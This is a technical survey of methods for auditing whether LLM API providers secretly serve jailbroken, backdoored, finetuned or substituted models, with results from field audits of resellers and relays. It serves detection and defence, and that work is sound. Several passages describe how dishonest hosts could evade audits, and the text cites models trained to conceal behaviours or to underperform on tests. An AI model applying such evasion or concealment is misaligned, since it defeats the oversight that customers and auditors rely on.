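Zhu and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B on either 500 harmless examples from Alpaca or 500 examples of answers to harmful questions. The test detected the change within the first pass through either set, after about 16 updates to the weights. Its power grew with further training and stayed above that of MMD and the KS test.

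The test therefore detects a change but can't show whether it is malicious. Flagging a secret finetune on harmless instructions is correct, since such a finetune also breaches integrity. But a flag doesn't justify telling customers that the provider has removed the model's safeguards. A difference in settings alone could also cause a flag, because the test is sensitive to the temperature and to limits on unlikely tokens.

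For all three 4-bit models, the rank-based test did worse on programming and maths questions than on everyday conversations. Gemma's area fell from 0.392 to 0.136 on programming. This agrees with the theory that a model nearly certain of its next token gives an auditor little information. The jailbreak tests used only everyday conversations, so a hidden jailbreak in a coding service may be harder to catch than those in the table.

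Everyday prompts are less efficient than borderline ones at detecting an ordinary jailbreak. The reference model answers the borderline questions discussed earlier one time in ten, and a jailbroken variant always answers them. If an auditor sends 100 of these questions and flags the provider at 16 or more answers, the false-alarm rate is 4% and the power at q = 10% is about 81%. The rank-based test on the same number of everyday prompts has a power of perhaps 50%. Everyday prompts partly make up for this by being harder to recognise, and they can reveal changes unrelated to refusals.

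### Variants that these experiments did not include

The area of 0.89 may not hold for other models or subtler jailbreaks. The models tested date from 2024 and had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and the jailbreaks were conspicuous role-play prompts, which can change the style of every answer. A careful provider would write a subtler prompt, such as an instruction to answer all questions fully and otherwise behave as usual. Zhu and colleagues measured how much the prompts changed everyday answers, not how well they removed refusals, so the results don't show whether a jailbreak can be both effective and hard to detect.

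Miao and colleagues found evidence that hidden text also affects newer models. Their test repeatedly asks a model multiple-choice questions, such as picking a letter, number or colour, and compares how often it picks each option. They added harmless instructions to otherwise unchanged models. A neutral persona was enough for the test to flag GPT-6 Sol in all 100 audits. Some neutral prompts and some that told the model to be a helpful assistant also led to flags, at rates that varied a lot between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits under each of the minor changes. Hidden instructions can evidently affect answers to questions unrelated to safety, but so can instructions that an honest provider might add.

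Zhu and colleagues did not test a variant that changes only rare answers. A host that uses an unrestricted model only when the ordinary one refuses might alter 1% of everyday answers. The number of prompts needed grows as 1/q², where q is the share of answers altered, so even a 50% chance of catching this host takes about 12,000 prompts instead of 100, and 1.2 million local answers. This assumes the altered answers are as unusual as those of the jailbroken models in the experiments.

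Cutting answers off at 30 tokens is another limit. It works for refusals, which usually show in the opening words, but it would miss a flaw planted on the fortieth line of a program or a product recommendation at the end of a long answer.

Zhu and colleagues also did not test a provider that knows how the audit works. They suggest that such a provider could send to the genuine model any prompts likely to produce unusual scores. The provider could probably go further, because it has the declared model's weights and can compute the same scores as the auditor. It could generate several altered answers to each prompt and return one with an ordinary score. This takes extra computing, which deters a provider that wants to save money but not necessarily one that wants to influence its customers.

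### Calibrating against many honest configurations

All the results for the rank-based test assume that the auditor knows the provider's settings and can reproduce them. When a provider doesn't document its settings, the auditor needs a composite null, which covers several possible settings. When Gao and colleagues audited commercial services, their null allowed both 32-bit and 16-bit weights, and they flagged a provider only if its answers differed significantly from both.

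*API-TAIL*, which the company TokenRhythm Technologies released in October 2026, allows 16 to 19 configurations. They include different temperatures, cut-offs for unlikely tokens, penalties on repeated words, lower-precision weights and a default system prompt. The test relies on honest changes of settings shifting all the answers a little, while swapping models on some requests makes a few answers stand out from the rest.

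Like the rank-based test, this test needs the declared model's weights and one answer per prompt. The auditor runs the declared model over each returned answer and measures the surprisal of every token, which is the negative logarithm of the token's probability. The auditor also uses the model's probabilities to calculate the total surprisal expected if the model had written the answer, and the standard deviation of that total. The answer's score z is its total surprisal minus the expected total, divided by the standard deviation. For example, an answer with a total surprisal of 38 nats, an expected total of 20 and a standard deviation of 5 has z = 3.6.

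Next, the auditor finds the single temperature between 0.30 and 1.80 that brings the sum of the batch's scores closest to zero. This temperature alignment removes most of the shift that an honest provider's unknown setting causes. The auditor then counts the answers whose z is still above 3.

The auditor sets the allowed count by simulation. For each honest configuration, the auditor generates answers locally, runs many mock audits and finds the count that an honest provider exceeds at most 5% of the time. The highest of these counts is the threshold for every provider. In the experiments, the thresholds for 200 requests were between five and eight.

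The company tried this on 26 commercial endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, two open-weight models. It had classed these endpoints as plain and honest because they used at least 8-bit weights or stated no precision, documented no added system prompt and applied the requested temperature. To simulate a dishonest provider, the company mixed real answers from other models into answers from the declared one. The table gives results for 200 requests. The substitutes are closely related to the declared models: the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, for Qwen, and the smaller Gemma-4-26B-A4B for Gemma.

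| Declared model and answer length | Highest false-alarm rate at any plain endpoint | Power at q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 30 tokens | 3.5% | 33% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 400 tokens | 0.2% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-31B, up to 30 tokens | 0.3% | 89% |
| Gemma-4-31B, up to 400 tokens | 6.9% | 100% |

An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. The wide set of configurations was necessary because, without the penalties on repeated words, the test would have flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short answers.

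*API-TAIL* also reports that the two older tests, the rank-based test and MMD, had no power on short answers at q = 10% with the same set of honest configurations. This is probably because they react strongly to settings such as temperature, so a threshold high enough to pass every honest configuration also passes a provider that swaps a tenth of its answers. MMD also had no power in a separate trial on Qwen with its usual ten answers per prompt and only 11 configurations, even at q = 25%.

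These results are consistent with the ones on small models because the tests made different assumptions about what the auditor knows. Zhu and colleagues compared the provider with one reference whose settings they knew, while the company assumed that it knew almost nothing about the settings. This assumption may be too pessimistic. All 26 endpoints used the requested temperature, so an auditor who checked this first could drop the configurations with other temperatures and lower the threshold. Whether the older tests would then regain much of their power is an open question. A provider that publishes its settings is much easier to audit.

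### Applying API-TAIL to altered variants

None of the six substitute models the company tested was jailbroken or maliciously finetuned, but some of the results suggest how the method would perform against such models.

The provider of one Qwen endpoint documents that it adds its own system prompt. The test flagged this endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, even though the set of honest configurations included a default system prompt. This is encouraging for detecting hidden instructions, since text added to every request can evidently make answers more unusual than a change of temperature can explain. But the flag is a false alarm if the declared configuration includes that prompt. The auditor could avoid this by adding the documented prompt to the honest set, provided that the host publishes the wording. A Gemma endpoint with a documented system prompt passed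 nearly every audit with short answers but failed 53% with long ones. It also used 4-bit weights and ignored the requested temperature, so the prompt may not be the cause.

A subtle alteration could be harder to detect when it is applied to every request than when it is applied to only some. If all the answers become slightly more surprising, the alignment step can treat the shift as a higher temperature and remove it. The method was built for a provider that mixes models, and it looks for outliers within a batch.

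Detection also requires the altered answers to be very unusual. For short Qwen answers, the auditor flags the provider when at least eight have a z above 3. If the provider alters 20 of 200 answers, about eight of those 20 must exceed that cut-off. Models whose refusals someone has removed by editing the weights probably wouldn't reach that rate on everyday prompts. In Young's measurements, such edits made the original models' answers less probable by at most 0.279 nats per token on average. If the edited models' answers are less probable under the original models by about the same amount, the difference is roughly 8 nats for a 30-token answer. With a standard deviation of 5 nats, that raises z by 1.7, so most altered answers would stay below the cut-off.

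For Qwen3.6-27B, the test's power differed greatly between two hosts. When an outside provider served the model, the test detected the alteration 69% of the time on long answers at q = 10%. When the developer's own platform served it, power never rose above 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers altered. Both hosts should have been serving the same model, so their settings presumably caused the difference.

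An altered variant may resemble the declared model even more closely than the previous release does. Lu and colleagues found that, on coding tasks, the everyday answers of derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B were closer to the default deployment's than some permitted deployments' answers were. When this happens, an auditor who tolerates all the permitted deployments will tolerate the altered variant too.

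A test designed to tolerate legitimate differences between deployments can also miss a jailbreak. *KBF* identifies a model by its stable answers, including repeated mistakes, to factual questions at the edge of its knowledge. It detected all 155 model substitutions that the paper considers economically relevant, with no false alarms in 16 controls, and remained robust when deployments varied. It would probably miss a hidden prompt that changes what the model refuses but not how it answers those factual questions.

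## Tests aimed at safety behaviour and small weight changes

An auditor who suspects that a provider has removed a model's refusals can send harmful requests to the served model and the reference model and count how many each refuses. The auditor can also test for changes in the weights, using prompts whose answers shift when the weights change even slightly. Such prompts could expose even a variant that misbehaves only after a trigger.

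### Counting refusals

Suppose the auditor sends 100 harmful requests to each model, and the reference model refuses 95 while the served model refuses 60. If both models refused at the same rate, the best estimate of that rate would be 155 in 200, or 77.5%. The gap between their measured refusal rates would have a standard deviation of √(0.775 × 0.225 × 2/100), or 5.9 percentage points. The actual gap of 35 points is about 5.9 times that, so z = 5.9. Chance alone gives a z above 1.64 only 5% of the time, so the two models almost certainly refuse at different rates.

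If the served model refuses 90 requests instead, z is about 1.3, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The auditor would need about 600 requests per model to detect a drop from 95% to 90% with a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power.

Since both models get the same requests, the auditor can also compare them request by request. Suppose the served model answers five requests that the reference model refused, and the two agree on the other 95. If the models were the same, each difference would be equally likely to go either way, so the chance of all five going this way would be 1 in 32, a p-value of 3.1%. If the served model instead answered eight requests that the reference refused, and refused three that the reference answered, the totals would still be 95 and 90, but the p-value would be 11%.

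### Judge error

A person or a program has to judge which answers count as refusals. If the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on both models, the errors only narrow the gap. For example, if it misreads one answer in ten, counts of 95 and 60 refusals become about 86 and 58, and z falls to 4.4.

Mistakes that differ between the models are worse. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) reports on a program that searches the start of each answer for refusal phrases. The program missed between 7% and 30.5% of refusals, depending on which version of the model wrote them. If two models each refused 95 requests and the program missed refusals at those two rates, it would count 88 for one model and 66 for the other. That gives z = 3.7, and the auditor would wrongly accuse an honest provider. This could happen if a documented system prompt made the model decline in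 unusual words.

Judge models disagree with one another too. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight evaluators on the same 1,040 answers to jailbreak attempts, 48 of which human labellers counted as successful jailbreaks. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, missed three of the 48 and wrongly flagged 20 other answers, while another classifier missed 21 and wrongly flagged six. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 and wrongly flagged 45. Its total of 58 was close to the human count even though most of its flags were wrong, so a plausible total doesn't show that a judge is reliable.

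People aren't a perfect standard either. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the two human raters agreed on whether the model had complied for 89% of answers. The paper's automatic judge called five answers compliant that both raters considered safe, and never made the opposite error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that such false positives inflate the reported success of jailbreaks, and recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

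An auditor can avoid most false accusations by reading the answers on which the two models seem to differ, without knowing which model wrote which. With 100 requests this takes perhaps an hour. This check won't catch differences that the judge missed.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

The test set should also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Models with their refusals removed answer more of these, and comparing refusals on the two kinds of request helps to explain a change in behaviour. If refusals fall on both, someone has probably weakened the model's safety behaviour. If they fall only on the harmless requests, the provider may be running a newer release that makes fewer unnecessary refusals. If they rise on both, a filter or a stricter hidden prompt is more likely. Harmful requests alone would show little of this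 rise, because the reference model already refuses nearly all of them.

Letting a judge model sort the requests would be unwise. In *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), six judge models recognised only 79% to 89% of 100 harmful requests, and one of the systems tested tended to flag borderline harmless ones.

A fall in refusals doesn't show that the provider intended it, since finetuning on harmless data can also cause one. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes auditing agents, which are language models that choose their own test questions. One agent got a harmful answer from a model finetuned on Alpaca, a harmless dataset, by disguising the request with a simple cipher. A single such answer is weak evidence of malice, and the auditor should check whether the reference model gives it too.

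### A test with a tolerance for change

Counting refusals reduces each answer to a yes or no, and the auditor has to fix the sample size in advance. The test in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) removes both restrictions. The auditor chooses a function that scores each answer from 0 to 1 for a behaviour such as toxicity, then compares the two models' score distributions. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the distributions is at most ε, a tolerance the auditor sets.

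The test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the models differ. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier answers to give higher values to scores typical of the reference model than to scores typical of the served model. After each new prompt, the auditor multiplies the stake by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where b is the reference answer's score and b′ is the served answer's. If the models differ by no more than ε, no betting strategy can make the stake grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every prompt and flag the provider as soon as the stake reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

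Suppose φ(b) − φ(b′) is always 0.02. With no tolerance, the stake grows by 2% per prompt and reaches 20 after 152 prompts. With ε = 0.0038, it reaches 20 after 188 prompts. With ε = 0.02, the stake shrinks and the auditor never flags the provider. Real scores vary, so the stake rises and falls along the way.

This keeps false alarms from accumulating in daily audits, because one continuous run of the test has at most a 5% chance of ever flagging an honest provider. But the stake may shrink during months when the provider is honest, and a one-day change may be too short to rebuild it.

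Richter and colleagues finetuned three open models to remove their safety training, saved ten versions of each, and scored their answers for toxicity. With ε = 0 and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It flagged unchanged models less than 5% of the time.

The test's tolerance was based on how far Llama-3-8B's toxicity scores moved when only its sampling settings changed. That distance was 0.0038, compared with 0.076 for a version trained to refuse less. With a tolerance of 0.0038 and 4,000 prompts, the test consistently flagged five versions finetuned on unrelated tasks. One of these was more toxic than the version trained to refuse less, so toxicity is a poor stand-in for refusals, and an auditor concerned about refusals should score refusals directly.

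The auditor can also handle a composite null by setting the tolerance ε to the largest distance between the reference model and any permitted configuration. But this also lets through a provider that alters few answers, because the distance used here is proportional to q, the share of answers altered. If the altered variant is at a distance of 0.076 and ε is 0.0038, a provider that alters less than 5% of its answers stays within the tolerance, and the test won't detect it however many prompts the auditor sends.

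Richter and colleagues say the test isn't designed to detect backdoors, which may never show up in general testing. The test also needs a behaviour that someone can score, and they note that nobody yet has a good measure of some behaviours, such as deception.

### Sensitive samples

Researchers developed tests that detect changes in a model's weights partly to catch backdoors. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) describes a customer who uploads a face-recognition model to a cloud service, where an attacker modifies it to identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as a particular person. The model still recognises everyone else correctly, so testing it on ordinary photographs does not reveal the change.

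The customer keeps a trusted copy of the model and uses it to make a sensitive sample, an input for which a small change in the weights has a large effect on the output. Starting from an ordinary photograph, the customer adjusts the pixels to maximise the size of the gradient ∂f/∂W, where W is the weights and f(W, x) is the model's output on input x, while keeping the picture natural. The effect is large even if the attacker designed the weight change to preserve the model's outputs on normal photographs.

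One sample can't cover every weight, because when a neuron outputs zero, slightly changing the weights leading out of it doesn't affect the answer. He and colleagues therefore choose samples that together activate as many neurons as possible. They detected over 99% of the altered models with fewer than ten queries, seeing only the top label for each picture.

### Tamper-sensitive fingerprints for language models

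A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one changed answer doesn't prove that the model has changed. *ESF* (Bai, Hu et al., 2025) therefore records the 50 most likely first tokens for each sensitive prompt, or fingerprint, and flags the served model if its first token is not on that list.

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, also look for prompts that the original model answers consistently. For each prompt x they maximise

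J(x) = S(x) − λH(x).

H is the entropy of the next token, which is low when the model nearly always gives the same one. S is the size of the gradient of H with respect to the weights, and λ sets the balance between H and S. The best prompts produce a predictable answer that a small change in the weights would disturb.

The auditor sends each fingerprint up to 100 times and checks whether tokens outside the recorded list appear too early and whether a change of temperature could explain the observed proportions. Since changing the temperature raises every probability to the same power, the auditor can find the power that fits best and test whether the remaining differences are too large to be due to chance.

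Hu and colleagues tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They finetuned the models on 5,000 examples. For the backdoors, 500 of these examples contained a trigger. The table gives the range across models.

| Change | Flagged with one fingerprint | Flagged with five |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, all weights trained | 76–89% | Over 99.9% |
| Backdoor, low-rank adapter | 35–55% | 96–100% |
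| Harmless data, low-rank adapter | 32–64% | 98–100% |
| 8-bit weights | 38–82% | 97–100% |
| None (false alarms) | 0.2–1.5% | 0–0.5% |

The auditor found the backdoors without knowing the trigger, which behavioural tests can rarely do. But the figures for five fingerprints look optimistic. Five independent tests that each caught 32% of altered models would together catch about 85%, not the reported 98%. Using five tests also gives an unaltered model more chances to fail, so the false-alarm rate should rise, but in the table it falls.

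The fingerprints also flag 8-bit copies, which mostly pass the rank-based uniformity test. An auditor who considers 8-bit weights legitimate would have to record how an 8-bit copy of the genuine model answers and allow for that too. Neither paper tested hidden prompts, which would probably also change the answers, but so would a harmless default system prompt that the auditor didn't know about.

Making fingerprints requires the model's weights, so only the developer can make them for a proprietary model. Hu and colleagues took about eight hours on two GPUs to make 100 fingerprints for a model with 7 billion parameters. The prompts look like gibberish, so a provider could easily filter them out. Spreading 20 sensitive tokens through 100 tokens of ordinary text made the prompts much less conspicuous.

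A provider that gets hold of the fingerprints can train its altered variant to keep answering them correctly. When Bai and colleagues simulated this, the detection rate for single leaked fingerprints fell to zero, but fingerprints kept secret still worked nearly as well as before. An auditor should therefore keep some fingerprints secret.

### Ownership fingerprints

Ownership fingerprints, by contrast, must survive finetuning so that a developer can recognise copies of its model. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) trains a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, and reports that the model still gives it after common kinds of adapter training. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) requires such fingerprints to tolerate certain changes in the weights, in how the prompt reaches the model and in sampling.

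An altered variant would pass an ownership test because it descends from the declared model. The two kinds of fingerprint could be useful together. A served model that passes the ownership test but fails the tamper test is probably a modified copy of the declared model. If it fails both, the provider is more likely running a different model.

### Tracking log-probabilities

An auditor doesn't need specially designed prompts if the API returns log-probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", request one token, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the server processes each request alongside others. The auditor therefore averages each token's log-probability over several requests, repeats this later, and takes the mean absolute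 difference between the two sets of averages. A shuffling test like the one for MMD then gives the p-value.

To measure sensitivity, they made 58 altered copies of each of five open models by finetuning them, deleting weights or adding random noise. The test could detect a single step of full finetuning. Adapters were harder to detect because they changed the weights less. In one small model, 256 steps of adapter training moved the weights about as far as one step of full finetuning. But the training was deliberately gentle, and a provider would probably have to move the weights further to change a model's behaviour noticeably.

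Only 164 (23%) of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that responded returned log-probabilities. The method also tests only the weights used to answer the letter "x", so it would miss a host that answers "x" with the original model but attaches a harmful adapter when a customer raises a certain topic. A host could also recognise the request and return stored values, although Chauvin and colleagues argue that this might create inconsistencies elsewhere.

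### Why near-ties are so sensitive

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) achieves similar sensitivity from text alone. Its method, B3IT, uses "Border Inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are tied, or almost tied, as the most likely next token.

A model gives every token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If only two tokens matter and the first token's score is higher by d, its probability at temperature T is 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)). Suppose finetuning raises d by 0.01. The table shows how much this changes the first token's probability when d starts at 0 and when it starts at 1.

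| Temperature | Tokens tied before the change | First token ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% to 50.2% | 73.1% to 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% to 52.5% | 99.995% to 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50% to 73.1% | No visible change |
| 0.001 | 50% to 99.995% | No visible change |

Near temperature zero, a small weight change takes the tied prompt from giving two different answers to giving only one, while the other prompt keeps giving the same answer. The paper proves more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small weight change grows without limit for almost any direction of change if the top tokens are tied, and vanishes if they aren't.

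Exact ties between token scores should be extremely rare, but computers store the scores with limited precision, and rounding creates many ties. Small fluctuations on the server then determine which token is chosen. To find Border Inputs, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that give more than one answer. The auditor then samples each of these 50 times to record the baseline. In later tests, the auditor sends five of the prompts three times each.

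An unchanged model that picks each of two tokens half the time gives three identical answers to a prompt 25% of the time. It does this on all of five prompts only 0.1% of the time, so an auditor who sees that result has good reason to think the model has changed.

The next table compares the methods by AUC, the probability that a test gives an altered copy a higher score than an unaltered one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Costs assume hourly tests for a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The second and third rows come from the 2026 paper, which used nine models and a wider range of changes, so small differences between rows mean little.

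| Method | Needs | AUC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| B3IT | Text | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| MMD at temperature zero | Text | 0.88 | $67 |
| MMD at temperature 1 | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.88 | $332 |

B3IT detected a single step of finetuning with an AUC of 0.87. The researchers found Border Inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, which makes the method available to many more customers than log-probability tracking. Neither benchmark included hidden prompts, but if a provider began adding one to every request, it would probably be easy to detect because it would change the context around the test input.

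### Change since a baseline

Both tracking methods compare a service's current behaviour with its own past behaviour. If the provider was already serving an altered variant when the auditor first tested the service, the auditor records that variant as the baseline. The service then passes later tests as long as the provider keeps serving the variant, and the tests flag a change if the provider restores the unaltered model.

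An alarm doesn't show that anything improper happened. Log-probability tracking found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints over about four months. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four of the companies about earlier changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. B3IT found eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. One of these matched a public notice from Together AI, the host, that it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to another.

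For an open-weight model, the auditor could take the baseline from a trusted local copy, but differences in hardware and software could then trigger an alarm. Border Inputs don't carry over reliably between hosts. A prompt that worked at one host was more likely than others to work at another host with the same model (odds ratio 2.4), but it was far from certain to. It seems better to use tracking to decide when to run a slower test against a reference model, as Chauvin and colleagues also suggest.

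### Audits with access to the weights

A host can check its own servers much more directly by computing a hash of the weights on each machine and comparing it with the hash of the approved version. A hash is a short number derived from a file's contents, and any change to the weights, including conversion to 8 bits, changes it. A matching hash doesn't rule out a hidden prompt. It also doesn't help an outsider because, as He and colleagues point out, a dishonest host can supply evidence from the original file while serving a different one.

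If the hashes differ, the host needs to know what changed. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) describes a test for weights that someone has edited to remove refusals. The test measures how the model's activations separate harmful from harmless requests and how its weights differ from a reference copy. The activation measure misses some edits that remove several directions at once. The weight measure catches those but also flags harmless adapters. Combined, the two measures reached an AUC of 0.95 on a collection of 273 models that included ordinary finetunes.

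The test averaged 89% accuracy across edited and unedited models from families that were new to it. If it is equally accurate on both, and ten of 1,000 models have had their refusals removed, it flags about nine of those ten and 109 of the other 990. The paper also reports two ways to defeat the test: giving the auditor a false reference copy and training the altered model to pass.

Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapters can find a wider range of changes. To build one, they finetuned several hundred copies of Llama-3.3-70B, each to have a known behaviour. They then trained a single adapter that makes each copy describe its own behaviour, and trained it again to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.

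The adapter exposed seven of the nine covertly finetuned cipher variants at least once, but its average success rate over five attempts, with five guesses allowed in each, was only 57.8%.

On a separate set of 56 models trained to conceal their behaviours, an auditing agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, with ten guesses per model. The next-best tool, which had no access to the weights, reached 53%. The adapter also produces false reports. With it, two models that deliberately underperformed on tests reported doing so in 33% of their answers, but similar models without this behaviour also reported it in 15.8% of theirs. A host could use such a report to decide what to investigate, but not as proof.

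The adapter works best when the copy of the model used to train it does not yet have the behaviour. In two cases where the copy already had it, the models reported the behaviour in only 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% otherwise. A host using this method should therefore train the adapter on a copy of the declared model that it has good reason to trust.

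## Audits of commercial services

Outsiders have audited more than 400 commercial services, most of them unofficial resellers. They found answers that didn't match the advertised model, relays that rewrote commands on their way to the customer, and stolen credentials. None of the audits confirmed a jailbroken or maliciously finetuned variant. This is only weak evidence that such variants are rare, because most of the audits looked for something else, and only one compared how services answered harmful requests.

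### Harmful requests at three resellers

To find resellers, Zhang and colleagues searched the code published with papers from two 2024 conferences for unofficial endpoints, then searched GitHub for other projects that used those endpoints. They found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had appeared at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each of three popular services, labelled A, E and H, for a total of 24 endpoints.

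They also tested three of the models on harmful requests from two benchmarks, 100 from JailbreakBench and 50 from AdvBench. They disguised the requests with four jailbreaks, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). The table gives the results that differed most from the official API's.

| Model and jailbreak | Benchmark | Official API | Resellers |
|---|---|---|---|
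| Gemini-2.5-flash, FlipAttack | JailbreakBench | 0.90 | 0.67–0.68 at all three |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, FlipAttack | AdvBench | 0.95 | About 0.82 at all three |
| GPT-5-mini, Base64 | JailbreakBench | 0.02 | 0.04 at A |
| GPT-5-mini, Base64 | AdvBench | 0.01 | 0.05 at A |

A jailbroken variant should give more harmful answers, so the lower Gemini scores don't point to one. FlipAttack writes requests backwards, so the model has to decipher a request before it can give a harmful answer. The resellers' Gemini seems to have been worse at reasoning. It answered about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly at all three services, compared with 84% at the official API. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have served the real model with its reasoning switched off or reduced to save money. Such a model might fail to decipher some harmful requests and so appear safer than it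 is.

These scores don't rule out a jailbreak either. Under FlipAttack, the official model already gave harmful answers to nearly every prompt, so a variant without refusals could hardly have scored higher.

GPT-5-mini's score doubled from 0.02 to 0.04 on one benchmark and rose fivefold from 0.01 to 0.05 on the other. Each rise is equivalent to only two more fully harmful answers, out of 100 requests on the first benchmark and 50 on the second. If one model gives two harmful answers in 100 and another gives four, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

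If a jailbroken variant had served every request, the score would have been far above 0.04, but a variant that served only a few requests could have produced that score. For example, if the official model scores 0.02 and the variant always scores 1, serving the variant on 2% of requests gives about 0.04. Because the sample is small, the result would also fit a variant that served up to about 7% of requests.

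The researchers also ran Gao and colleagues' equality test on the answers to harmful requests. It found a difference from the official API in 13 of 18 comparisons, including all six for Gemini-2.5-flash. The test detects any change in wording, so this doesn't show that the resellers' answers were more harmful. Sending harmful requests without a jailbreak would have checked more directly for missing refusals.

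Some resold models refuse more than the official version. When Wu and colleagues put harmless questions to Claude Opus 5 through one relay, it refused 29 out of 135 times, compared with once through the official API. A filter or a stricter hidden prompt could explain this. Another relay disabled three of the researchers' access keys after safety refusals, without giving a reason. Auditors who send harmful requests therefore risk losing their accounts, which may be one reason so few field studies send them.

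### Which model answered

Zhang and colleagues identified the models behind the 24 endpoints with LLMmap, a tool that sends a set of test questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but less closely than the official API did.

Some of these matches probably name the wrong model. The model that two of the resellers sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with only 9 billion parameters. But it scored only two to eight percentage points below the official GPT-5 on problems from a mathematics competition, which such a small model could hardly have done. Something had changed the answers to the test questions, but presumably not a switch to GLM-4-9B.

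The researchers built six endpoints to measure how often their methods were wrong. Three served the declared model, and the other three served a different one.

| Method | False alarms on honest endpoints | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3% | 5% |
| Equality test | 4.67% | 18.67% |

At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average, so chance doesn't explain 11 failures. But none of the six test endpoints imitated a reseller that adds instructions to the declared model. *KBF* reports running LLMmap on honest endpoints under six configurations, five of which included a role prompt. LLMmap raised false alarms in 19 of 30 trials, and the equality test in 29. That version of LLMmap also made more mistakes without added prompts, so the two error rates aren't directly comparable. Still, some of the 11 failures may come from hidden instructions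 given to the declared model. Those instructions could be a jailbreak or something ordinary, such as a coding assistant's standard prompt.

*KBF*'s own method, which compares answers to obscure factual questions, is much less affected by such prompts. In a field audit of eleven relay platforms, it flagged 12 of 42 endpoints. On the six platforms reported in detail, it flagged 7 of 28, two of them close to the threshold. On the worst platform, 47.9% of the answers from Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the reference answers, compared with 4.3% when the researchers queried the reference again.

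The pattern of flagged endpoints suggests cost-cutting. Ten of the 12 offered Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive models in the audit. Seven platforms sold Opus at both a low and a higher price. The test flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive version on one. An operator who wanted to remove refusals would have no obvious reason to do so mainly for the customers who pay least.

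Wu and colleagues also found more discrepancies at cheap relays. They tested 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, and asked each model 25 questions five times, using questions that the official model answered correctly and cheaper models often missed. Accuracy differed from the official API's for at least one model at seven of the ten relays that charged less than the developer, and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence that cheap relays are worse is suggestive but not strong. The sample left out relays that required cryptocurrency or lacked an English interface, so it may miss some of the least reputable sellers.

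The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. Five that had been flagged no longer were, and two were newly flagged. Most of the lost flags had come from small differences close to the threshold, but some changes were large. At one relay, GPT-6 Astra was 24 percentage points less accurate than the official model in the first round and three points less accurate in the second. At another, its accuracy went from two points above the official model's to 25 below. Its wrong answers there included a claim that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, although its answers to the same questions were correct on other attempts. This would make sense if the relay was sending some requests to an older model.

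A relay that passes one audit may therefore fail the next. Wu and colleagues never retested the official API against itself in the same way, so they can't say how many flags would have changed even if the relays had stayed the same.

These tests are poorly suited to finding jailbroken variants. Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily change which facts it knows, so a jailbroken copy of Claude Opus 5 could answer all 25 questions correctly. Even the substitution of a related model can be hard to detect. In simulations where a relay sent a quarter of its GPT-6 Astra requests to the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the test flagged the relay only 4% of the time.

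### Thousands of unexplained input tokens

Token counts give the strongest hint of hidden instructions. For one question, the official API counted 36 input tokens, while three relays counted 4,416 to 4,418. A fourth relay added nearly the same amount to its GPT-6 Astra requests. A fifth added about 59,500 tokens to Claude Opus 5 requests. Its answers also referred to disabled tools, which could happen if the relay had wrapped each request in a coding assistant's instructions.

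Hidden instructions would produce a fixed surplus like this, and about 4,200 tokens is enough for a jailbreak, but altered token accounting would produce the same surplus. Wu and colleagues could check the account balance at only one relay in this group. Customers there paid for the extra tokens, so the relay had a financial reason to inflate the count.

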